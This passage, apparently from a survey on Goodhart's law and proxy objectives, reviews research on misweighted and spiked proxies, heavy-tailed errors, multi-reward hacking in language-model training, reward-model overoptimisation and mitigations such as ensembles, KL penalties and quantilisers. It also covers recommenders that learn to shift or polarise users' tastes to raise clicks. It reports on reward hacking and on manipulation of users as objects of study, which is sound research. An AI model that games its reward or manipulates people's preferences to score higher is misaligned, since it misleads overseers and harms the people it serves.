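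Cross and colleagues give the example of a system that runs a restaurant's kitchen. It has been trained to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, it can buy expensive ingredients and make a few good meals, or buy cheap ones and make many poor meals. Every point along that tradeoff is on the frontier, so a proxy can rise with satisfaction and still be highest where the system has given up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. The owners may have assumed that a system trained to value both would compromise between them.

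The theorem allows proxies of any increasing form, while a mixed objective is usually a weighted sum. On a smoothly curved frontier like the feed's, the optimum of a sum with some weight on every attribute never reaches a corner, but lopsided weights can bring it as close as you like. For example, welfare falls to 10.3 when revenue counts a hundred times as much as each of the other attributes.

### The rare shape that total catastrophe needs

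Even the worst point on the frontier is usually better than the worst feasible state. The restaurant could always throw some meals away and serve fewer that were just as bad. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the very worst state only if some state has no feasible state above or below it, so that any move away from it raises one attribute and lowers another.

Swapping two weights can take people from the best feasible state to the worst. Suppose that the feasible states form a rhombus with corners at (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4), and that welfare is x + 3y. The best state is (0, 10), with a welfare of 30, and the worst is (10, 0), with a welfare of 10. A proxy of 3x + y also rises with both attributes, but it is highest at (10, 0).

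Cross and colleagues call such regions possible but not very natural. It is hard to imagine a practical case like this one, where nobody could reach (3, 3) by simply wasting resources. They consider the opposite case, where no tradeoff proxy can do any harm, equally unnatural. That would happen if one state had the most of everything, since there would be nothing to trade off.

### Systems that agree with people almost everywhere

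Cross and colleagues also study a test that checks how often the system's values match human values, without looking at attributes. In their finite version, the world has a limited number of states, each with a value between 0 and 1. The test allows the system to be wrong about at most a fraction β of the states.

The paper's example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People want both trains to go straight on. Sending one round a turn wastes time, and sending both round makes them crash.

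| Switches | Human value | System's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system is right about three of the four states, but it ranks the crash highest. Suppose a Boltzmann optimiser starts with an equal chance of each state. The chance of a crash rises from 25% at k = 0 to 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50. The expected human value falls from 0.5 to 0.49, 0.26 and less than 0.01.

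Theorem 4.1 generalises this. If people don't consider any state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever the test allows even one wrong state. One state is 1 in 4 with 2 switches and 1 in 1,048,576 with 20.

The requirement is looser if people consider some states perfect, with a value of 1. The system can't value the worst state above 1, so an error about that state alone can at most make it tie with the perfect ones. A proxy is catastrophic only if the system also undervalues every perfect state. Under Theorem 4.2, if people assign at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass only if the test allows more errors than there are perfect states. For example, if 99 states out of 1,000 are perfect, a test that allows errors on fewer than 10% of states rules out a catastrophic proxy. It does not rule out a tie, so the system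 could still pick the crash from among the states it values most.

In the continuous version, states are points in a box, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms. Each value function is continuous and covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the test if the chance of a disagreement larger than α at a randomly sampled state is below β. By Theorem 5.1, a catastrophic proxy can pass this test however small α and β are, and whatever people value.

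The proof starts from the human value function and adds a thin spike at the worst state, so the system gives that state a value of 1. It also trims the highest and lowest values slightly so that nothing else reaches 1. It then adds a downward spike elsewhere so that the function still covers the whole range. The thinner the spikes are, the less likely the test is to sample one.

For instance, suppose that the world is a line from 0 to 1, that each point's true value is its position, and that the test requires a proxy to be within 0.1 of the true value on more than 99% of the line. One proxy uses the true values trimmed to between 0.05 and 0.95, but adds an upward spike of width 0.003 at 0 and a downward spike of width 0.006 in the middle. It passes the test because it is off by more than 0.1 only within the spikes, which cover 0.9% of the line. But it is highest at 0, the worst state.

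The amount of harm depends on optimisation pressure. Only the first 0.00016 or so of the line scores above the trimmed top value of 0.95. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 100 random points has less than a 2% chance of sampling that stretch, so it nearly always chooses a good state. A system that picks from 100,000 points will almost certainly sample it and choose a state that is nearly the worst, so tests of the first system would be weak evidence about the second.

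Checking the worst state directly would help only slightly. Cross and colleagues point out that if the test sampled only that state, no proxy that passed could be totally catastrophic, but a proxy that passed could still bring welfare arbitrarily close to the minimum.

### When a small error stays small

A spike is a very different mistake from a slightly wrong weight. A tradeoff proxy can't have a spike at the worst state if other states have more of everything, because it must rank those states higher.

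Errors that are small in every state can also do only limited harm. Suppose that the proxy is never off by more than 0.05. It may overrate the state the system chooses by 0.05 and underrate the best state by 0.05, so the chosen state is at most 0.1 worse than the best. Slightly wrong weights in a sum produce errors that are small everywhere if the attributes are bounded. But a proxy can pass the test in Theorem 5.1 and still be badly wrong in a small part of the world, and nobody could check every state of a large world to rule this out.

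An error in the weights can look small but be large compared with what the system can achieve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give some reward for an instrumental goal, which is worth reaching only because it leads to something else. In its main example, the proxy gives the instrumental goal a twentieth of the reward it gives the final goal. Reaching the final goal commits the system to a long stretch with little reward, so the system gets the most proxy reward by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

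Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final goal is worth 100 and the system can reach it once every 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. If the proxy wrongly gives 5 for each step spent at the instrumental goal, staying there scores 50 times as much and achieves nothing. A designer who compared the 5 only with the 100, and not with the average of 0.1, would miss the problem.

### Whether training would produce such proxies

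The main objection to these theorems is that they prove only that bad proxies exist, which is no reason to think that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues accept this. They describe the spiked proxy as "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies to be well aligned under a strict test.

Estimating the danger requires knowing how likely training is to produce each value function. Machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions, which might make spikes unlikely. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can give a function almost any probability. Settling the question would require an assumption about which functions count as simple under real training methods.

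The objection is weaker against Theorem 6.1. It would be strange for training to produce a spike at the worst state of the world, but a feed could count revenue five times too heavily simply because the company cares about revenue. In the feed, lopsided weights alone lower welfare from 18 to 15.1.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports early experiments with plausible mistakes in objectives. One such mistake, which it calls misweighting, is to include the right terms but balance them wrongly, as a traffic system might with commute time and acceleration. The researchers trained systems on nine faulty proxies across four environments, though only some of the proxies were misweighted. As the systems became more capable, true reward fell in five of the nine cases and behaviour changed suddenly in four. The researchers chose the proxies themselves, so five out of nine is not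 an estimate of how often real objectives fail.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat human values as random and ask how much information about those values an objective must contain for a very capable system to avoid catastrophe. They define catastrophe as an outcome whose value to people falls below a safety threshold, which can be set as high as the value people would get from a system that knows nothing and does little.

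In the simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only some outcomes turn out to be attainable. The objective must identify many safe outcomes because most of them will be out of reach. The information needed is at least 1/p times a second factor, where p is the chance that a given outcome is attainable, and the second factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, p is one in a million, and the system must reach a safe outcome at least half the time. The second factor is then about 4 bits, so the objective must contain at least 4 million bits of information.

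That is only half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply, so the pessimistic conclusion depends on larger numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The result also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Reward models, however, predict ratings of new answers from ratings of similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes, where a system can generalise perfectly within each group but not at all between groups. They argue that the requirement would remain very large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. So their result gives a reason to expect bad proxies only if human values are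 as patternless as their model assumes.

They also prove that, however little information the objective can contain, some proxy improves on the do-little baseline if the optimisation is weak enough and some baseline policies are better than others. This is again an existence result, and it gives designers no method for finding that proxy or deciding when to stop optimising. Cross and colleagues likewise favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the highest-scoring actions.

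### Mixtures that may be good enough

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that many different weights would be acceptable. In *Very different, very adequate outcomes*, he imagines an AI that maximises q·Up + (1 − q)·Uh, where Up measures how far people's preferences are satisfied and Uh measures their pleasure. If q were 5%, people would generally be happy, and the AI would follow their preferences when that didn't make them unhappy. If q were 95%, they would get whatever they preferred unless it caused them great misery.

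These two settings could lead to very different worlds over the whole future of the universe, but Armstrong argues that neither would be a disaster and that few people would risk the universe's survival to move q within that range. He thinks the danger is at the extremes. If q is near 0, people would be happy but would have no say in what happened to them. If q is near 1, they might always be miserable, as in some forms of depression where a person suffers but is unwilling to change.

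One commenter asked why 5% was not already too close to 0. If lowering q from 100% to 5% halved how well preferences were satisfied, and preferences turned out to be all that mattered, the change would be as bad as a 50% risk of losing everything. Armstrong conceded that his argument was "handwavy". He thinks no value of q is the true one, because human preferences are partly undefined and contradict each other. Losing something they value also bothers people more than gaining it pleases them, so the important thing is that every preference has some influence.

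But a weight of 5% may have little influence, depending on the shape of the frontier, as in Theorem 6.1. Suppose that preferences (x) and pleasure (y) can each range from 0 to 1. If the frontier is the quarter circle from the helping example, a weight of 5% leaves preferences at only about 5% of their maximum. If the frontier bulges further outwards, with x⁴ + y⁴ at most 1, they reach 37%. If it is a straight line, with x + y at most 1, they stay at 0. Armstrong's claim is plausible where people can have a lot of one thing while giving up little of the other, but it fails where each gain in one requires an equal loss in the other.

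Another reply was that q means nothing until the two measures are on a common scale, since doubling the numbers for pleasure doubles its influence. If the scale for pleasure were 100 times too large, an apparently even split would give preferences an effective weight of about 1%, outside Armstrong's range. He suggested having people rank how intense their preferences are against how intense their enjoyments are, and thought a rough method would be good enough as long as it avoided crazy results.

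Another comment showed how a reasonable-looking scale could go wrong. Humans can feel pain far more intensely than pleasure. Suppose the scale runs from −100 for agony to 5 for bliss and is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The difference between mild unhappiness at −2 and contentment at 2 becomes about 0.04, so the AI would accept constant mild unhappiness in return for a small gain in preferences. The commenter thought this outcome was much better than many others, but still not very good.

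Armstrong's baseline is an AI that maximises a random utility function, which is a much lower standard than having no AI. Both terms in his mixture are also things that people want. A mixed objective with a non-welfare term may not have such a wide safe range. In the helping-and-exploiting example, welfare is 0.95 when helping gets 95% of the weight and −0.95 when it gets 5%.

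## Whether combining several imperfect proxies cancels their errors

Each spiked proxy that Cross and colleagues construct is badly wrong in one small part of the world. If designers averaged ten such proxies with spikes in ten different places, nine would correctly give any one bad state a low score, so the average would also be low. More generally, independent errors should partly cancel, so a mixture of proxies should be safer than any single proxy. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) suggest that good rules for combining proxies might be key to weakening Goodhart's law.

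### When errors cancel and when they don't

Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 options whose true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each proxy gives the true value plus an error that follows the same distribution. The system averages the proxies and picks the option with the highest score. With a perfect measure, it would pick an option worth 3.24 on average.

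| Proxies averaged | True value of the choice, independent errors | True value of the choice, half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 2.54 |
| 16 | 3.14 | 2.62 |
| Unlimited | 3.24 | 2.65 |

Four proxies remove nearly two-thirds of the loss if their errors are independent, but no number of proxies gets past 2.65 if they share a blind spot. For example, ten survey questions about single videos would all leave out sleep. If every proxy leaves out the same attribute, their sum does too, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted attributes applies to it.

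Averaging also does not correct for a term that is not meant to measure welfare, such as ad revenue. The gap between ad revenue and a viewer's welfare is not random error, so other terms cannot cancel it.

The errors in the table make the chosen option worse than the best available, but it is still much better than a typical option. Rare, huge errors are more dangerous. Suppose ten proxies have independent errors, but one also overrates one option in 10,000 by between 1,000 and 2,000 points. This adds at least 100 points to that option's average score across the ten proxies, enough to rank it above every option without such an error.

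| Options searched | Chance that at least one has the huge error | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.1 |

Searching more options improves the choice at first, but then starts to favor options that score well because of errors. With 100,000 options, any one of the nine sound proxies alone would have led to a far better choice, worth about 3.1. Taking the median of the ten scores would solve the problem here, because one extreme score barely moves a median. But this works only when all the scores measure the same thing, and clicks, revenue and survey answers measure different things.

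### Why the tails matter

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of more extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the fact that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, usually only one of them is extreme. Suppose the sum is 10. If both quantities follow the standard normal distribution, which has a light tail, a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 and 0. If the probability density of each is instead inversely proportional to the cube of its size, 9 and 1 is about 21 times as likely as 5 and 5.

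A proxy score is also the sum of the true value and an error. If the two are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected true value of the highest-scoring options then approaches the average for all options as selection gets stricter. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though the result is no worse than choosing at random. If the error is independent of the true value and has a light enough tail, the expected true value instead keeps rising, provided the true value has no upper limit.

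El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution, true value rises and then levels off as the proxy increases. If the errors instead follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, true value rises and then falls sharply to what a random choice would give.

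Their results also suggest that if a proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and its errors have heavy tails, picking from less than about the top 14% may be counterproductive. Picking safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the errors were normally distributed, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 would remain informative until the system was picking roughly the top one in 50 billion. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence of safety unless one also knows something about the tails of the errors.

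El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 settings of an algorithm in a simulated recommender. The proxy used to score them underestimated how much past viewing affected what the user wanted, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The setting with the highest proxy score achieved 986 on the goal, while the best setting achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems.

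Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good choice if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow the standard normal distribution. The proxy is noisy for ordinary options, those with true values between −1 and 1, and exact for the rest. Its errors average zero at every true value, and their tails are light. But a hard enough search mostly finds ordinary options whose errors inflate their scores, so the true value of the choice can't rise much above 1.

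Majka and El-Mhamdi study a worse case, in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where the true value is low. Optimizing the proxy then drives the true value towards its minimum, and does so faster when the tail of the errors is lighter. We therefore need to know where the large errors occur as well as how heavy the tails are.

### Training on several rewards at once

A mixture can also fail when every reward in it is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with GRPO, a method that generates several answers to the same prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. One experiment gave maths answers one reward for being correct and another for being under 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). An answer could earn both, since short correct solutions exist. Another experiment gave the second reward to any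 negative answer. This imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the correct answers were negative.

For Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, the share of test problems solved within four attempts was:

| Training reward | With the brevity reward | With the negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum of the two | 22.0% | 4.1% |
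| 90% correctness, 10% the other | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| The lower of the two | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Constraint | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| Second reward only for correct answers | 58.1% | 63.2% |

After training on the equal sum with the brevity reward, the model's answers averaged nine tokens and were guesses with no working. The model still solved more problems than the untrained model, but did worse than one trained on correctness alone. Training on the mixture with the negative-answer reward was worse than no training.

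Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to differences in how easy the rewards are to earn. Suppose one behaviour always earns the easy reward and is correct 10% of the time, while another earns the easy reward 10% of the time and is correct 91% of the time. Adding the two rewards gives averages of 1.10 and 1.01, so training settles on the first behaviour, even if the model initially prefers the second. But if correctness accounts for 90% of the value and the easy reward for 10%, the first behaviour is worth 0.19 and the second 0.83.

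A smaller weight on the easy reward would fix this example, but it doesn't work reliably in GRPO, because GRPO divides the scores in each group of answers by their spread. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and only one is short, the short answer gets the same boost whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.1. With the negative-answer reward, a weight of 0.1 was safe for Qwen3-4B, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B collapsed at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5, only later at lower weights.

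The remedy in the last row of the table is a gate, which gives no reward for a wrong answer, half the reward for a long correct answer, and the full reward for a short correct one. This made Qwen3-4B's answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone did, with a small loss of accuracy. The gate needs one reward that deserves priority. Li and colleagues choose it by briefly training on each reward separately and taking the one that changes the model least, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a match with what people want. No program can check true welfare the way it can check a maths answer, so a gate on a satisfaction rating would carry over all the errors in the rating.

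Other experiments found that the total reward can rise while performance on the main goal falls. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave equal weight to accuracy, format and length. Over five training steps, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. On three maths tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after. But the same mixture raised the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar failure in an agent with a five-part reward, where accuracy began to fall around step 1,302 while the measures of good behaviour kept rising.

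Yuan and colleagues had more success with weights that change during training. Their method gives more weight to any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. It raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy to 60.7%. But the equally weighted average of accuracy, format and length was 66.8, compared with 75.4 for fixed weights, so a designer who judged the two methods by that average would have chosen the less accurate model.

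*MO-GRPO* (2025) found that GRPO neglects rewards that vary little between answers. It reports that putting each reward on a common scale solved this in its tests, but Li and colleagues found that the method collapsed in theirs. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that using several rewards to train image generators helped somewhat, by delaying shortcuts and making them less severe, but the shortcuts could still take over after enough training.

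### Earlier experiments with reward models

Older experiments concern errors in the reward model itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and called its ratings the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on labels from the large one, then optimised answers to raise the smaller models' ratings, called the proxy score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

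"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits curves to the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. The curve is d(α − βd) when the system picks the best of n answers, and d(α − β log d) when it learns by reinforcement learning. Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly they fade. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gold score has risen by 2.5 at d = 5 and is back to its starting level at d = 10.

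This fall is puzzling if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They suggest that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiment depended on quality, with the answers the proxy greatly overrated tending to have features that lowered their gold-model scores. Alternatively, they suggest, the reward models in that experiment might have had heavier tails.

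*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studied mixtures of reward models that each measured a different aspect of a text. It found that the correlation between the components affected when further optimisation began to reduce quality. A designer who finds a safe limit for each component separately may therefore have the wrong limits for the mixture.

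An ensemble is closer to the averaging example because it combines several reward models that predict the same ratings. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, scored an answer by the lowest rating any model gave it, or by the average rating minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that ensembles helped, but they did not end the problem because the models shared some errors, which disagreement between them can't reveal.

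### Thresholds and worst scores

A constrained method maximises one term while keeping the others within set limits. Moskovitz and colleagues adjusted the weights during training so that the system gained nothing by pushing a component past the point where it stopped tracking quality. The limits prevent a large gain in one term from making up for a failure in another. However, someone must find those limits by checking outcomes against a better measure, and a system might still meet a limit by gaming the proxy. Li and colleagues tested a version of this method, shown in the constraint row of their table, and it did no better than a sum. They had adapted it to a different task, so this is weak evidence against the original.

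A maximin rule scores each option by its worst term. If one option scores 10 and 0 on two terms and another scores 4 and 4, maximin picks the second, although the first has the higher sum. Soft maximin gives low scores extra influence without ignoring the rest, for example by summing −e^(−m) over the terms m. The first option then totals about −1.00 and the second about −0.04, so soft maximin also picks the second.

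Maximin would work well in the example with ten proxies, since one huge overrating can't raise the lowest score. But a single proxy that badly underrates a good option can rule it out. Maximin also needs a common scale, as Armstrong's mixture of preferences and pleasure does, and it can remove the reward for useful behaviour. In Li and colleagues' table, taking the lower of the two rewards gave a long correct solution nothing, while a short guess earned the full reward whenever it happened to be right.

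### Staying near a trusted baseline

Designers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the trained system close to a baseline system whose behaviour they already know. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the baseline gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A trained system that gets a reward above 1,000 in 1% of tries, instead of one in a billion, raises its average reward by at least 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gets a reward above a million once in 100,000 tries, it gains at least as much at a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. It would then behave almost exactly like the baseline, so its true value would hardly change.

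This may not be a practical problem for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues searched for inputs that scored unusually high on one of their open reward models. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. But their search did not cover every possible input.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) proposes a different penalty, based on how often the system and the baseline reach each situation and take each action there. This catches small differences in action that add up, such as slight changes in steering that take a car off the road. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which penalises a large increase in the frequency of a rare event much more heavily than KL divergence does. Making a one-in-a-million event happen 1% of the time gives a KL divergence of about 0.08 but a chi-squared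 divergence of about 100.

The penalty comes with a lower bound on the true gain. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true value in the baseline's behaviour, and D the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Measured in standard deviations, the true gain is at least (proxy gain − √(1 − r²)·D)/r. If r is 0.8, D is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375. With the same r, if D is 2 and the proxy gain is 1, the bound is −0.25, so true value might fall.

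Keeping a system near its baseline limits how much it can improve. If the baseline is a feed full of clickbait, most of the harm remains. A penalty for moving away from the baseline can also slow the damage without preventing it. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, runs with and without a KL penalty showed similar shortcuts once they reached similar rewards.

### Stopping early and choosing at random

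*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) proposes a stopping rule that, unlike Neth's, doesn't require designers to notice when welfare falls. The paper treats the proxy and the true reward as directions in a space of possible behaviours. If the angle between them is at most 30 degrees, no step within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction can reduce the true reward. Training begins by moving straight along the proxy's direction, but limits on what the system can do eventually force it to turn. Under the rule, designers stop training before it turns more than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction.

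Stopping early this way guarantees that true reward never falls along the way, but designers need a trustworthy bound on the angle. The looser the bound, the earlier they must stop. With a bound of 80 degrees, they could take only steps within 10 degrees of the proxy's direction, so they would give up most of the possible gains to avoid a loss that might never have happened.

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor describes in *Quantilizers* (2016), restricts how the system chooses an action. It takes a baseline distribution of actions, keeps the top-scoring fraction and picks one of those at random, weighted by baseline probability. If it keeps the top 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the baseline, so the expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline's.

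In the example with ten proxies, a quantiliser that kept the top 1% would pick a hugely overrated option only 1% of the time, and its choices would be worth about 2.5 on average, however many options it searched. Picking the highest-scoring of 100,000 options would give a choice worth 0.1. However, a quantiliser rarely finds exceptional options even when the proxy is right. The chance of having picked at least one overrated option also grows with repeated use, reaching about 63% after 100 independent choices. And if the baseline has even a small chance of causing a disaster, making that disaster 100 times as likely could be unacceptable.

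### Whether agents with several goals are safer by default

Some people expect a powerful AI to be safer with several goals than with one. They argue that designers would need to get only some of its motivations right, and that having more goals makes it more likely that at least one favours people. Critics reply that adding goals doesn't make the AI safer if none of them relates to human welfare.

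Donald Hobson makes a related objection in a comment on Clarke (2020), *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, a post about AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. He argues that averaging many badly thought-out goals wouldn't produce human values, because each goal depends on details of the present world. For example, if designers define a rise in the stock market by what appears on television news, a powerful system could broadcast false news. Goals like this might work well in familiar conditions but all fail together outside them, and averaging would not remove the errors they share.

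Even if one goal favours people, how much it protects them depends on how the agent combines its goals. In the content-feed model, a goal pursued alone would reach 10, but one of 1,000 equally weighted goals would reach only about 0.32. Under a maximin rule, the same goal could rule out any plan that treated people badly. In Li and colleagues' experiments, giving correctness half the weight was not enough to protect it when another reward was easier to earn. Those experiments used small models trained on two rewards, so they are weak evidence about a powerful agent with many goals.

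## How a system can raise its score by changing people

A proxy can contain errors before any system optimises it, and combining several proxies may cancel some of them. But if the proxy is based on people's clicks, ratings or stated satisfaction, the system can also create errors by changing those people. It can earn a higher rating by serving people better, by changing what they want, or by finding the people whose approval is easiest to win, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

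A feed's average rating can rise even if nobody likes the feed more than before. Suppose half of its users rate it 8 and the other half rate it 4, so the average is 6. If the less satisfied half leave, the average rises to 8. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues that distinguishes this kind of effect, where a system may gain users who are easier to serve, from one where it may change the users it already has.

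### When changing a taste pays better than serving it

Suppose a feed shows a viewer one video on each of two evenings and tries to maximise the sum of the viewer's two ratings. At first, the viewer rates gardening videos 5 out of 10 and conspiracy videos 2. But after watching one conspiracy video, the viewer would rate the next one 9 and a gardening video 3.

Two gardening videos score 5 + 5 = 10. Two conspiracy videos score 2 + 9 = 11, so the feed scores highest by showing the viewer something they dislike to change their taste. Removing ad revenue from the objective would not help, because changing the viewer's taste would still produce higher total ratings.

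A system that planned only one evening at a time would show gardening videos, which are rated 5, rather than conspiracy videos, which are rated 2. Planning further ahead makes it worthwhile to accept larger initial losses. If it took ten evenings of conspiracy videos to change the viewer's taste, the system would lose 30 points compared with showing gardening videos. It would then score 4 points more each evening than with gardening videos, and would be ahead after eight more evenings.

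Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this for cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. If the changed person would give higher ratings on average in the long run, the best plan for a system that looks far enough ahead is to cause the change, however much that lowers ratings at first.

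A short planning horizon isn't always safer, though. Clickbait may please users at first but make them trust the feed less later. A system that optimizes only for the next click will keep choosing it, while a system that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Whose preferences count

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, has a set of states, a set of actions, the chances of reaching each state after each action, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the one reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The researchers call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of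 acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

The two evenings of videos are a small version of one of their examples, and they are ambiguous in this sense:

| Taste used to judge both evenings | Two gardening videos | Two conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's taste on each evening | 10 | 11 |
| The original taste | 10 | 4 |
| The changed taste | 6 | 18 |

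Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts, and find a serious cost in each.

A system that scores each video by the viewer's taste at the time ends up recommending the conspiracy videos. Carroll and colleagues think this is close to what recommenders do when they learn to maximise long-term engagement. Scoring everything by the viewer's final taste is worse, because it favours a conspiracy video even over a single evening. The viewer would have rated the video 2 beforehand but rates it 9 afterwards. They liken this to the usual way of training chat models on human feedback, since people judge an answer after they have read it.

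Judging the system by original tastes protects this viewer, but it can also trap people. If someone already believed in conspiracies when they joined, the system would keep reinforcing the belief, and would try to restore it if they began to doubt it. This standard can also make people miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI judged by his original preferences should push him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he is.

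Using the preferences a person would have developed without the AI can lead to the same result, and it stops the AI from helping people improve on those preferences. Forbidding the AI from changing preferences at all may leave it with almost nothing to do. Considering only the next step fails in the clickbait case. Designers could instead pick one set of preferences as correct, such as what the person would want without cognitive biases, but then they must decide which preferences count as correct.

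The last rule allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could have. Among those plans, the AI picks one on the Pareto frontier for these sets of preferences. If the viewer would have watched gardening videos anyway, the rule allows only gardening videos, because any plan with a conspiracy video is worse according to the viewer's original taste. This rule is the safest of the eight, but in many situations it allows only inaction.

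These examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would. They also assume that the designers know all of a person's possible preferences and how actions change them. Real designers know much less, which would make the problem harder.

### Recommenders that polarise their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning algorithm would discover this kind of strategy by itself. Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Some research has found that exposure to opposing views can polarise social media users, though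 the simulation greatly simplifies this effect.

The algorithm learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter showing left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the users' leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not shift the centrist user's tastes, so it showed articles that matched them.

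This can increase total clicks. Suppose, for example, that eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%. Showing those eight instead of left-wing articles reduces expected clicks by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, but the next 15 left-wing articles then add 15 × 0.35 = 5.25.

A much cruder method did about as well. It chose sources at random for the first ten articles, then stayed with whichever source had done best. But training runs repeatedly produced the polarising strategy, so even a small advantage may lead a system to settle on manipulation.

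Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation and used an algorithm that is guaranteed to approach the best strategy in a problem this simple. Their result therefore shows that an optimiser will use such an effect if it exists. It doesn't show how strong the effect is in real people, or whether a commercial recommender could find it.

### Penalising changes in taste

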